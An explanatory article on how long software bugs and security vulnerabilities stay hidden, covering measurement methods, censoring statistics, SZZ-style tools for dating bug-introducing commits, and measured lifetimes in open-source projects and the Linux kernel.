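# How long software defects and vulnerabilities stay hidden before discovery

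## What a hidden defect is and how its hidden time is measured

A software defect, or bug, is a mistake in a program's code that can make the program behave wrongly under some conditions. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites estimates of 3 to 20 defects per thousand lines of code, and ten to a hundred times fewer after thorough review. Many are found within months, but others stay in the code for years while people use the software. A defect is latent while it is present in the code but unknown to the people who maintain it. Researchers' estimates of the average time defects stay latent range from under one year to about seven. Much of that variation comes from the dates they chose to compare.

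One latent defect sat in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, from August 2006 to August 2025. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced it through the kernel's version history. The defect was in code that tracks network connections. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using each connection record, and it frees the record's memory when the count falls to zero. In 2006 a developer fixing a different bug introduced a case in which the kernel raised the count twice but lowered it only once, so the count never reached zero. Memory leaked slowly, and on machines that run containers (isolated compartments for programs) the clean-up of a closed container might never finish. The developer who fixed the defect in 2025 noted that he had to run one test in a loop for about twenty minutes before the problem appeared.

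### Defects, failures and vulnerabilities

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a mistake in the code, and here means the same as a defect. When the program runs the faulty code, the result may be an error, which is a wrong value or condition inside the system. A failure happens only when an error makes the service people receive differ from the service they should receive. In the Linux case, the missing check was the defect, the count that was one too high was the error, and the container that would not close was the failure.

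A vulnerability is a defect that someone could use to break a system's security, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. Many defects are not vulnerabilities. Some vulnerabilities are useless to an attacker because no path through the program leads from the defect to anything of value. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not patched. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about it. A vulnerability that becomes public usually receives a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, although many never get one.

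Programmers record their work in commits, each of which is one change in a project's version history, marked with its author and date. Because projects keep the whole history, a researcher can look years later for the commit that introduced a mistake and the commit that removed it.

### The life of a vulnerability

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes the life of a vulnerability using five dates. A programmer introduces the vulnerability, someone finds it (perhaps a maintainer, perhaps a criminal), someone discloses it to the public, the maintainers publish a fix, and the owners of the affected machines install the fix. The danger ends only when the last owner has installed it. Any of the intervals between these dates can be zero. For example, if a researcher reports a flaw privately, the maintainers can announce the flaw and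 the fix on the same day. Some makers, more often those of proprietary software, patch silently and never disclose the flaw.

A defect's code lifetime is the time from the commit that introduced it to the commit that fixed it. Measuring this requires some decisions, because a defect can have several introducing or fixing commits. One CVE for the kernel's Bluetooth drivers covers missing checks introduced by five commits over eight years. Another kernel flaw was introduced in 2015 and removed about a year later, when a developer tidied the code without marking the change as a security fix. It came back with a new feature six months after that and lasted less than a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues measure from the first introducing commit to the last fixing commit, so the second flaw's lifetime includes the six months when it was absent. They do this because people who run "stable" versions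 install only critical fixes and would probably never have received the accidental one.

By this measure, the average across eleven open-source projects was 1,501 days, or about four years. The "seven years" that people also quote comes from Ablon and Bogart at RAND, an American research organisation, who had access to the records of a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits for them. They measured the time from when the group found a flaw to when it became public, which averaged 6.9 years. This excludes any time the flaw was in the code before the group found it.

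A third common figure, 312 days, covers a shorter period, from the first recorded attack on a vulnerability to its public disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, searched data from 11 million computers running Symantec antivirus software for files that exploited vulnerabilities before their disclosure, and found 18 such vulnerabilities. Dumitraș, in *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks*, gives a range of 19 days to 30 months, with a median of 8 months, and treats the figures as lower bounds because earlier attacks may have gone unrecorded.

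In a later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues note that the date a flaw was introduced is typically unknown. They instead counted from the product's last major release before the flaw was discovered to the patch. The two product categories with the longest spans, both kinds of IT infrastructure, averaged 1,115 and 1,078 days. If a defect had already survived several major releases, this method leaves out all the earlier years. Researchers with the full version history can measure the span more accurately, but they also have to infer which commit introduced the defect.

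The time from discovery to disclosure is only part of the time from introduction to fix, yet its average is nearly three years longer. This is because the two studies describe different flaws and average them differently, and the difference in averaging matters a good deal. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws whose finders had a reason to keep quiet, and their calculation allows for flaws that were still secret when the study ended. Alexopoulos and colleagues averaged over vulnerabilities that somebody had already found and fixed.

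### Why nothing goes wrong for years

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input activates it. "Input" here includes the surrounding conditions as well as the data a user types. The kernel leak, for example, required a certain sequence of operations while the machine was short of memory. Other defects depend on timing. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first, and Qu notes that the bad order might come up once in a million runs. Until the necessary condition arises, the faulty program behaves exactly like a correct one, so watching it run cannot reveal the defect.

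Someone also has to supply the input that triggers the defect, whether an ordinary user by chance, a tester on purpose, or an attacker searching for it. The test that triggered the kernel defect was short and easy to run, but apparently nobody had run it in that way, for that long, and followed up on the result.

A defect can stay hidden even after it causes an error, because somebody still has to notice. An error can vanish before it does any harm, for example when the program overwrites the wrong value before using it. A failure can also occur without any warning signal. A slow memory leak may become noticeable only months later, when the machine runs out of memory, and an operator who restarts the machine removes both the symptom and the evidence. Sometimes people disagree about whether a failure has occurred. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system can meet its specification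 exactly and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the mistake is in the specification and may become clear only through its consequences.

A person who reads the code carefully can skip this chain and find a defect that has never caused a failure. Defects can also disappear without anyone finding them. Of the 207 exploits in Ablon and Bogart's data, 21 relied on flaws that later code revisions had removed, although nobody had publicly identified them as vulnerabilities.

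### Exposure and age

Calendar time is therefore a poor measure of how much opportunity people have had to find a defect. A better measure is exposure, meaning the amount and variety of use, testing and inspection that the code has received. (Security writers also use the term "window of exposure" for a different idea, the period when systems are at risk.) Ten-year-old code that few people run may have had less exposure than a popular program gets in its first month. Alexopoulos and colleagues mention models of vulnerability discovery that replace elapsed time with a product's market share, or with the total number of months that all its users together have spent using it.

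The kernel provides some evidence that the distinction matters. In Qu's data, bugs in the drivers for CAN bus, a network used inside vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, while bugs in the code for graphics processors lasted 1.4 years. She thinks this is probably because CAN bus is a niche with little test coverage, whereas the graphics code has dedicated fuzzing. Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. This is a correlation, and the two kinds of code differ in other ways, but the pattern is hard to explain by age alone.

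How long a defect stays hidden depends on both how much the code is used and how varied that use is. The connection-tracking code with the nineteen-year leak is part of the core of Linux networking and was used heavily all that time, but almost none of that use involved the one sequence that triggered the leak.

Exposure can also shrink when people search less for defects. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite earlier research in which the rate of newly discovered vulnerabilities either did not fall over time or may have fallen because people were searching less. A period with few bug reports can therefore mean that the code has few defects or that few people are looking for them.

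### The bugs nobody has found yet

Every study of hidden time ends on some date, and on that date some defects are still hidden. Their lifetimes are unknown, except that each is at least as long as the time the defect has already stayed hidden. Statisticians call such data right-censored. Medical researchers meet the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

Averaging only the bugs found so far underestimates how long bugs stay hidden, because it leaves out the ones that last longest. Suppose programmers introduced ten bugs into a project ten years ago. People have found six of them, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 years, which gives an average of 18 ÷ 6 = 3 years. The other four are still in the code after ten years. If somebody found all four today, the average over all ten would be (18 + 40) ÷ 10 = 5.8 years, and it will be higher if they stay hidden longer.

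The median works better here. The fifth of the ten bugs was found after 5 years and the sixth after 6, so the median lies between those values whatever happens to the other four. An average requires an assumption about when those four will be found. A common one is that each hidden bug has the same chance of discovery in every year, however old it is. The average is then estimated by dividing the total time all ten bugs have spent hidden by the number of discoveries, which gives 58 ÷ 6, or about 9.7 years, more than three times the naive figure. Ablon and Bogart likewise took their median of 5.07 years from the part of the record they could observe, and used the constant-chance assumption to get their average of 6.9 years.

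They could do so because the private group's records listed the flaws that were still secret. A public bug database has no such list, so nobody looking at the project above would know that it had four more bugs, or even that it had any more.

Censoring also explains how two honest analysts can report opposite trends. Suppose a project starts in 2010 and its programmers never get better or worse. Each year they introduce three bugs: one surfaces after a year, one after five and one after ten. An analyst collects every fix up to the end of 2025 and sorts the bugs in two ways.

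| Year of fix | Average lifetime | Year of introduction | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | 1 year | 2010–2015 | 5.3 years |
| 2015–2019 | 3 years | 2016–2020 | 3 years |
| 2020–2025 | 5.3 years | 2021–2024 | 1 year |

Defect lifetimes can appear to change over the years even when the programmers and the testing have not. They appear to grow when defects are grouped by the year they were fixed, because a young project cannot yet contain old bugs. Grouping by year of introduction makes lifetimes appear to shrink, because the recent bugs that take longest to find have not surfaced yet.

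Real data show both rising and falling lifetimes. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of vulnerabilities rose by about 43 days a year when grouped by year of fix. Qu grouped kernel bugs by the year they were introduced and found that the average fell from 9.9 years for 2010 to 0.8 years for 2022. The two data sets differ, and either trend may partly reflect real improvement or decline, but neither is evidence of it by itself.

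Qu recognises the problem and proposes a fairer comparison, the share of each year's bugs that people found within one year. That share rises from 0 per cent for 2010 to 69 per cent for 2022. The 0 per cent is hard to believe, because she identifies bugs through a tag in which a developer names the commit that caused the bug, and only about 28 per cent of the kernel's fixes carry it. If few developers wrote the tag around 2010, her data would miss the bugs they caught quickly. The shares for recent years have a different weakness, since they leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. In the imaginary project, where nothing improves, the same calculation gives 33 per cent for the earliest group of years, then 50 and 100 per cent for the later groups.

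## Dating the introduction of a bug from version history

A code lifetime runs from the commit that introduces a bug to the commit that fixes it. The fix is usually easier to find, because developers tend to describe it in the commit message. They don't label the commit that introduces a bug, because they believe the code is right, so researchers have to identify it afterwards. For thousands of bugs, they need a program.

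### The SZZ algorithm

Most of these programs descend from the SZZ algorithm, which takes its name from its inventors' initials. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, reasoned that if a fix changes a line, the previous commit to change that line probably introduced the bug. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Find a fixing commit. The program looks in commit messages for numbers that match entries in the project's bug database. It then checks each match, because a message such as "Updated copyrights to 2004" could otherwise pass for a fix of bug number 2004.
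2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. Look up which commit last touched each of those lines. In Git, the version-control system that most open-source projects use, the command for this is called "git blame".
4. Discard any commit that is later than the bug report, since it cannot have caused a problem that someone had already reported.

In the inventors' worked example, a user reports a bug on 3 April 2003, and the fix affects three lines of a Java file. Developers had last changed those lines on 12 February, 23 May and 10 June. The May and June changes came after the report, so only the February commit remains a suspect, and the line it added divides a number by zero. The algorithm does keep some commits made after the report, such as one that was itself an attempted fix, because a failed repair can be part of the problem.

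### Where the method fails

SZZ works when the introducing commit added lines that the fix later changes or removes. Many bugs do not follow this pattern. If a programmer forgot to write a check, the fix only adds it, so there is no old line to look up. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found that 17.47 per cent of bug fixes in the Linux kernel only add lines. Among the security fixes that Li and Paxson collected from 682 open-source projects for *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, the share was 22.8 per cent.

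Cosmetic changes cause a different error. A developer who re-indents a faulty line or moves a bracket becomes the last person to have touched that line, so the bug looks younger than it is. The same can happen when someone moves a function to another file or renames a variable.

Sometimes the commit that introduces a bug changes different files from the commit that fixes it. In one kernel bug, a developer changed a constant that several files shared. Each of those files then needed a unit conversion, and the developer missed one. The fix corrected the missed file, but that file's history does not include the change to the constant. For 7.2 per cent of the kernel's fixes, SZZ failed because the introducing commit had changed only other files.

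Bugs are hardest to date when harmless code later becomes harmful. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) reports four such cases among 79 Java bugs. In each, an early commit contained a weakness that caused no trouble until a later commit changed how the program used that code. The same test, run at several points in the history, passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix. Either commit could count as the origin, and a flaw in the video library FFmpeg has two possible introduction dates for this reason. The choice depends on whether a study measures how long the weakness was in the code, which starts at the earlier commit, or how long users were at risk, which starts at the later one.

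In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) built 279 small artificial histories to test such conditions separately. They ran four SZZ tools in nine configurations, and none passed any of the 17 cases in which the bug was an omission or a deletion. PyDriller, a widely used tool, passed 161 cases overall, while a rule that always names the second commit in the history passed 160. Only 97 of those cases were the same, so PyDriller was doing more than guessing, but the nearly equal totals show that judging these tools by a single score can be misleading.

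### What the variants repair

Researchers have published many variants of SZZ, most of them designed to exclude irrelevant commits. AG-SZZ ignores changes to comments, blank lines and formatting, and tracks lines as their positions in the file shift. MA-SZZ also skips commits that change no code, such as those that merge two branches of a project or alter a file's permissions. RA-SZZ also ignores refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. It relies on software that recognises refactoring in Java, so it does not work for the kernel, which is written in C.

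Two simpler variants choose a single candidate commit, the most recent in R-SZZ and the largest in L-SZZ. V-SZZ, which is meant for vulnerabilities, instead traces each line back to the commit that created it, because vulnerabilities are often there from the start. Lyu and colleagues found some support for this in the kernel data. In 3,115 fixes, the introducing commit came before the latest change to the line, and in 1,489 of those, the first version of the line was already faulty.

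None of these variants helps when a fix only adds lines. A-SZZ is meant to handle such fixes by tracing all the lines in the block of code around the addition.

### Developers' own records

To test a variant, researchers need bugs whose origin is known. The inventors of most variants judged the results themselves by reading code from projects they had not worked on. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, used a better source, the projects' own developers, who occasionally name the introducing commit when they fix a bug, as in "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d". The researchers searched 19.6 million commits on the code-hosting site GitHub and extracted 1,930 fixes with a clear statement of this kind.

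Kernel developers routinely record which commit introduced a bug when they fix it. Since October 2013 they have done this with a line in the commit message that starts with "Fixes:", followed by the first 12 characters of the introducing commit's identifier and its title. Reviewers see this tag with the rest of the change. Fewer than 200 fixes carried it in 2013, but 11,000 to 13,000 a year have done so since 2019. Lyu and colleagues collected 76,046 tagged fixes and examined a random 383 by hand. In 81 per cent, the tag clearly pointed to the cause of the bug. In 2 per cent they could see no connection, and in 7 per cent they did not know the kernel well enough to judge. Most of the others pointed to an incomplete earlier fix or to the commit that first added the feature.

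This history probably explains Qu's 0 per cent for 2010, because any fix within a year would have come well before developers adopted the tag.

The tag also cannot date a bug to before April 2005, when the kernel's Git history begins. Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded vulnerabilities traced to the first Git commit from their test data, because using that commit's date would have understated their age.

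### How accurate the variants are

Researchers score each variant on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the commits it identifies that introduced the bug, and recall is the share of the true bug-introducing commits that it identifies. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

On the full set of kernel fixes, the original SZZ had a recall of 0.58 and a precision of 0.42, so more than half of the commits it named were wrong. Its F1 score was 0.49. The other five versions that Lyu and colleagues tested scored between 0.46 and 0.51, with AG-SZZ and MA-SZZ slightly below the original. The versions tended to succeed on the same bugs, so combining them would not help much. In the data of Rosa and colleagues, R-SZZ had the best score, 0.61, which rose to 0.64 when they removed commits made after the bug report.

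Language models have improved on these scores. In *LLM4SZZ* (2025), a model either ranks the statements most likely to be at fault, which the program then traces, or chooses among candidate commits. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSZZ*, let a model search on its own through the history of a line, a function or the whole project. In one case, the agent traced a bug fixed in a storage driver to a shared library that a developer had rewritten four years earlier, which looking up only the changed lines would have missed.

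Kondo and colleagues gave even fewer instructions. They provided Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a project's history and the fix, and asked it to find the commit that introduced the bug. It usually read a list of earlier commits, then opened the ones that looked relevant. Only 1.3 per cent of the Git commands it ran were "git blame".

The table gives F1 scores from three tests. Scores in different columns are not directly comparable, because the bugs differ.

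| Method | Rosa and colleagues: 1,115 fixes in eight languages | AgentSZZ paper: 1,500 kernel fixes | Kondo and colleagues: 79 Java fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| AG-SZZ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| MA-SZZ | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| RA-SZZ | 0.39 (80 Java fixes only) | – | 0.33 |
| R-SZZ | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| LLM4SZZ | – | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| AgentSZZ | – | 0.75 | 0.69 |
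| Claude Code | – | – | 0.77 |

Some of the remaining errors are in the test data. Claude Code disagreed with the developers' label at least once in 22 of the 79 cases. The researchers judged that Claude Code was wrong in six of these, the label was wrong in seven, and the other nine were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed the doubtful labels, 67 cases remained, and Claude Code's score rose to 0.938. That score is probably too high, because they looked for alternative commits only where Claude Code had disagreed with the label. They also could not rule out that the model had learned about some of the bugs in training. Still, Claude Code had the highest score before the corrections too.

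### Estimating a date without finding the commit

A study of average lifetimes needs only a reasonable introduction date for each bug, not the exact commit, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared three ways of estimating these dates, using 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins maintainers or researchers had already traced: 885 in the Linux kernel, 226 in Chromium (the code on which Google Chrome is built) and 60 in the Apache web server. The vulnerabilities' true average lifetime was 1,248 days.

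The first method is the lower bound that Li and Paxson used. They dated every line that a security fix changed or deleted, and took the most recent date as the date of introduction. They chose this date to be cautious, but saw that it was sometimes far too late. The method gave 6.5 per cent of vulnerabilities a lifetime of less than ten days, and on inspection they found that somebody had recently edited the same area of code for another reason. Compared with the known origins, the method underestimated lifetimes by 347 days on average, more than a quarter of the true average.

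The second comes from VCCFinder, a tool that Perl and colleagues built to flag risky commits. It also looks up the lines around any code that the fix added, then picks the commit that comes up most often. Perl and colleagues checked 96 of its choices by hand and reported that 96 per cent were right. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that it picked the right commit only about 40 per cent of the time. They attribute the difference to how hard it is to identify these commits by hand. A person who checks a single plausible candidate may accept it without knowing that a better one exists.

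The third method, which they developed themselves, takes an average of all the candidate dates and gives more weight to commits that come up more often. If commit *i* has the date *dᵢ* and comes up *bᵢ* times, the estimate is:

estimated date = (*b₁d₁* + *b₂d₂* + … + *bₙdₙ*) ÷ (*b₁* + *b₂* + … + *bₙ*)

Suppose a fix traces back three times to a commit from January 2010 and once to a commit from January 2014. The weighted average is (3 × 2010 + 1 × 2014) ÷ 4 = 2011, or January 2011. The lower-bound method would use the January 2014 commit, and VCCFinder's rule would choose the January 2010 commit. If the fix was made in January 2016, the three methods would give lifetimes of five, two and six years, respectively. The code may not have changed in January 2011, but that does not matter if the aim is only to get the average lifetime right.

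This method can also date many bugs whose fixes only add lines, because it looks up the lines before and after an added block. It does this for a single added line only if that line contains a function call or certain keywords, such as "if" or "return".

On the test data, the weighted average overestimated lifetimes by a mean of 117 days, about a third of the lower bound's error. However, the errors had a standard deviation of 933 days, so the estimate for a single vulnerability could easily be off by two and a half years. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore used the method only for groups of at least 20 vulnerabilities. They calculated a margin of error of ±395 days for a group of 20 and ±176 days for a group of 100.

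Those margins are valid only if the errors average out to zero. That was roughly true for Chromium but not for the kernel, where the estimates were about 12 per cent too long, a bias that a larger sample would not correct. The method estimated change over time more accurately. For the kernel vulnerabilities in the test that were fixed between 2011 and 2020, true lifetimes rose by 155 days per year and estimated lifetimes by 163.

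### When a line of code is still the same line

The margins also assume that the errors are independent. But one large reorganisation of a project could change the apparent age of thousands of lines at once, pushing many estimates in the same direction. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) found that in 120 TypeScript projects, two thirds of the lines that moved to another file did so in 0.6 per cent of the commits.

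Gurov measured how long lines of code last, whether or not they contain bugs, and described ten mistakes that can distort the answer, including six from Gurov's own earlier work. The one that matters most for dating bugs is treating a line as deleted when someone has only moved or edited it. With that mistake, half of all lines seemed to disappear within 1.3 years, compared with 3.0 years when Gurov followed lines through moves and edits. Options for "git blame" can follow a moved line and ignore changes in spacing, but the command treats a line as new if someone has renamed a single variable in it, so tracing a bug this way often makes the bug look younger than it is.

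Another of the ten mistakes is to ignore censored lines, meaning those whose removal was never observed. About three quarters of the lines in Gurov's main sample were still in place when the data ended, or had left in a way that did not count as removal. An analysis of the removed lines alone found that only one of fifteen features, such as a line's length or its position in the code, had a statistically significant link to how long the line lasted, while a method that used all the lines found six such features.

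Gurov also looked for these practices in 22 published studies of how long pieces of code last. Nine explained how they followed code through renames and moves, and seven did not mention it. Readers of those seven cannot tell whether a short lifetime means the code was deleted or somebody renamed a file.

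## Measured lifetimes in eleven open-source projects and the Linux kernel

Alexopoulos and colleagues applied their weighted-average method to eleven widely used open-source projects, all written mainly in C or C++ and each with at least 100 CVEs. They could link 5,914 CVEs, about half of the total, to a fixing commit and estimate a lifetime for 5,436 of them. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days (just over four years), and the median was 1,078 days (just under three years).

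| Project | What it is | Mean lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | web browser | 758 | 585 |
| FFmpeg | video library | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox | web browser | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux | operating-system kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| QEMU | machine emulator | 1,744 | 1,554 |
| Wireshark | network traffic analyser | 1,834 | 1,475 |
| Apache | web server | 1,900 | 1,576 |
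| PostgreSQL | database | 2,337 | 2,140 |
| OpenSSL | encryption library | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP | programming language | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| tcpdump | network traffic recorder | 3,169 | 3,236 |

Chromium, Firefox and Linux accounted for about three quarters of the vulnerabilities, so the overall mean mostly reflects those three. If each project counts equally, the mean is 1,943 days. The table is also a poor ranking of quality because a vulnerability cannot be older than the code it is in, which limits how long lifetimes can be in young projects.

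### The exponential curve

Most of the vulnerabilities had fairly short lives, and longer lifetimes were steadily rarer. An exponential distribution described this pattern better than the alternatives that Alexopoulos and colleagues tried. It needs only one number, the mean, to give the share of vulnerabilities still unfixed after *t* days:

share remaining = e^(−*t* ÷ 1,501)

Under this formula, half of the vulnerabilities remain after ln 2 × 1,501, or about 1,041 days, a quarter after 2,082 days and an eighth after 3,123. People fix about 22 per cent of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, however old those are. The formula matches the pooled data well. It predicts that 90.4 per cent of vulnerabilities last no more than 3,520 days, and the actual share was 90 per cent.

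The fit is excellent up to about 4,200 days, which covers 94 per cent of the data, and still good at 5,000. The formula predicts around 100 vulnerabilities with lifetimes over 6,000 days, or about 16 years, which is more than the data contain. The curve has no upper limit, but a vulnerability's lifetime can't exceed the age of the code.

Lifetimes in single projects fit an exponential distribution less closely. The median of an exponential distribution is 69 per cent of its mean. Chromium is the nearest to this in the table, with a median 77 per cent of its mean, while tcpdump's median is higher than its mean. The dating method may be partly responsible, because averaging several candidate dates seldom gives a very short lifetime.

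The curve covers only vulnerabilities that somebody found. It gives no half-life for all the vulnerabilities in a program, because nobody knows how many are still hidden.

### Why fixed vulnerabilities are getting older

The average age of vulnerabilities when they were fixed rose by about 43 days a year. The rise was clear in Chromium, Linux and Apache, and less certain in QEMU, OpenSSL, PHP and PostgreSQL, which had less data. The other four projects had no particular trend.

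Alexopoulos and colleagues considered two explanations for the rising average lifetime. The optimistic one is that programmers introduce fewer vulnerabilities than they fix, so those that remain are getting older. The journalist Jonathan Corbet reported in 2010 that a prominent kernel developer held this view. The developer said that new code-analysis tools were uncovering ancient flaws, so developers were removing security holes faster than they added them. The pessimistic explanation is that programmers introduce vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fix them, and the average rises because the code itself is getting older.

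The distribution of lifetimes stayed exponential while its mean rose. If the optimistic explanation were right, young vulnerabilities should have become rare among the fixes, and the distribution should have changed shape, so Alexopoulos and colleagues think the pessimistic explanation is more likely. The average age at fixing also rises in the imaginary project in the first section, although its programmers never get better or worse.

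More hopefully, the researchers found that vulnerabilities were younger on average than the code in general. For each year, they measured code age from the date each line of a project was last changed. Average code age and average vulnerability lifetime moved together, but the two would also be equal if every line were equally likely to contain the next vulnerability found. Old code therefore yields fewer vulnerabilities than its size would suggest, either because people have already removed many of them or because they search there less.

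Alexopoulos and colleagues favour the first reason. In Chromium the gap widened over the years, which they interpret as a sign that parts of the code are maturing. They doubt that people search old code very differently from even older code, but they did not measure this. In Qu's kernel figures, bugs lasted three times as long in the little-tested CAN bus drivers as in the graphics code, so attention may vary a lot within one project.

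### Ordinary bugs in the kernel

Qu studied kernel bugs whether or not they had a CVE. She collected every fix with a "Fixes:" tag, which gave 125,183 pairs of introducing and fixing commits. After she removed invalid records, the mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57 per cent of the bugs within a year, but 13.5 per cent lasted more than five years and 4.2 per cent more than ten.

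By comparison, the kernel vulnerabilities in the eleven-project study lasted 4.7 years on average. One likely reason for the difference is that developers catch many new bugs before the next release. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that such bugs often never get a CVE, so a study of CVEs misses many of the shortest lifetimes.

Qu had first looked only at fixes from 2025, which gave a mean lifetime of 2.8 years. She considers that sample skewed by a backlog of old bugs. But the full history is skewed the other way, because the kernel's Git history starts in April 2005 and a bug fixed in 2014 could appear to be at most nine years old. The 2.8-year figure is probably the better estimate of the age of the bugs that developers are fixing now.

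The oldest bug in her data is a buffer overflow (writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data) in code for configuring network cards. Its recorded lifetime of 20.7 years spans the entire Git history, so the bug may be older.

Developers fixed about 30 per cent of the bugs in their own code. These bugs lasted 0.88 years on average, compared with 2.59 years for bugs that somebody else fixed. *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) therefore recommends that developers stay responsible for their code for longer. That might help, but part of the difference would exist anyway, because the longer a bug stays hidden, the more likely the developer who introduced it is to have left.

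### Do some kinds of bug hide longer?

Alexopoulos and colleagues sorted vulnerabilities into six broad types. Across all the projects, the average lifetime ranged from 1,354 days for missing input checks to 1,761 days for basic coding mistakes such as infinite loops, except for a catch-all group that averaged slightly under 1,354. But within Chromium, Firefox and Linux, the three largest projects, the differences between types were not statistically significant, and in Firefox basic coding mistakes had the shortest average. The overall differences came from the mix of projects, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. If a type of flaw is common in a project where all flaws take long to find, it will look hard to find in general.

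In their study of 682 projects, Li and Paxson had reached a different conclusion. The median lifetime was 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a website to run database commands, and 781 days for buffer overflows. They suggested that website flaws may be found sooner because thousands of visitors can stumble on them and the faulty code is often short and easy to check. They reported that balancing the data across projects did not change the result, but Alexopoulos and colleagues still attribute it to the mix of projects.

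Qu's data, which cover bugs from only one project, also seem to contradict them. Race conditions lasted 5.1 years on average, but deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, lasted only 2.2 years. Kernel vulnerabilities caused by races lasted about as long in the data of Alexopoulos and colleagues, at 1,905 days, or 5.2 years. Everything else surfaced much sooner in Qu's data than in theirs.

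This is again probably because of which bugs get a CVE. A deadlock freezes the machine, so somebody notices, while a race may silently corrupt data and cause a failure elsewhere. If developers quickly fix the bugs with obvious symptoms, few of those bugs will appear in a study of CVEs. Qu's types are rough, though, because she assigned them from keywords in the commit messages, and more than half of the bugs had no type.

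Li and Paxson found almost no correlation (−0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1) between a vulnerability's severity score and its lifetime. This is not surprising, because developers cannot hurry to fix a serious flaw they don't know about.

### The nineteen-year leak

The leak in the connection-tracking code of netfilter, a kernel component, shows that a bug can remain even when developers edit the lines around it.

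When a program requests a list of network connections, the list may not fit into one message. The kernel then sends what fits, keeps track of the connection where it stopped, and raises the count on that connection's record by one so that nothing frees the record before the listing resumes. It lowers the count once it has moved past that connection. The leak occurs if the kernel resumes and then stops again at the same connection, because it raises the count a second time but still lowers it only once. In *netfilter*, the message that accompanied the fix, Westphal (2025) calls this case very unlikely but possible.

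In 2006, a developer trying to fix a deadlock introduced the mistake by removing one of the steps that lowered the count. Ordinary listings still worked, and even when the leak occurred, the program that had asked for the list received no error. The visible symptom came later, during the clean-up of a closed container, when Westphal's test made a kernel process spin. On a machine that never closes a container, the leak would probably only waste a little memory.

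Developers also had opportunities to find the leak by reading the code. One of them removed the line that raised the count while changing the locks around this code. The kernel still lowered the count at the end of the function, so it went down without having gone up. Neira Ayuso (2011), in *netfilter*, fixed this by restoring the line that January, which brought the old leak back. Westphal had also fixed a similar leak in a neighbouring function before he found this one.

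"git blame" would probably also misdate this bug. The line that raises the count returned to the code in 2011, so the command would date the bug more than four years too late. The 2006 date comes from the tag Westphal wrote.

Westphal saw that the kernel needed only a marker for where to resume, not a count, so he stored a marker instead of adding the missing check. He also said that another function seemed to have the same problem.

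### Are developers finding bugs faster?

Qu's most hopeful result is the rise in the share of each year's bugs that developers fixed within one year:

| Year of introduction | Bugs in the data | Fixed within one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,033 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 31% |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 54% |
| 2022 | 11,090 | 69% |

Developers began to use the tag only in late 2013, so the first figure was almost certain to be zero. The tag was still unfamiliar in February 2014, when Keller (2014), in *doc*, proposed adding it to the kernel's guide for contributors as a new feature. Almost all of the 1,033 bugs from 2010 therefore survived until at least 2013.

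The 2014 figure has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose developers always fix 60 of every 100 bugs within a year. If they tag 20 per cent of their fixes in 2014 and 80 per cent in later years, the data for 2014 will contain about 12 of the quick fixes and 32 of the slow ones, so the share fixed within a year will appear to be 27 per cent.

Censoring distorts the figures for recent years because some slow bugs have not yet been found. If 60 of 100 bugs from 2022 are quick to be found and 40 are slow, the true quick share is 60 per cent. But if developers tag 80 per cent of the fixes and have so far found only half of the slow bugs, the data will contain 48 quick fixes and 16 slow ones, a quick share of 75 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show that a rise like the one in Qu's table can occur without any improvement.

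The years 2018 and 2022 are easier to compare because the tag was in wide use by then. Developers fixed about 6,100 bugs from 2018 and 7,700 from 2022 within a year. Future discoveries will not change these counts, but they will add to the number of bugs that took longer to fix. When Qu collected her data in January 2026, developers had had seven or eight years to find these slower bugs from 2018, and had fixed about 5,200. They had had only three or four years for those from 2022, and had fixed about 3,400. If the second number also reaches 5,200, the share of 2022 bugs fixed within a year will fall from 69 to about 59 per cent.

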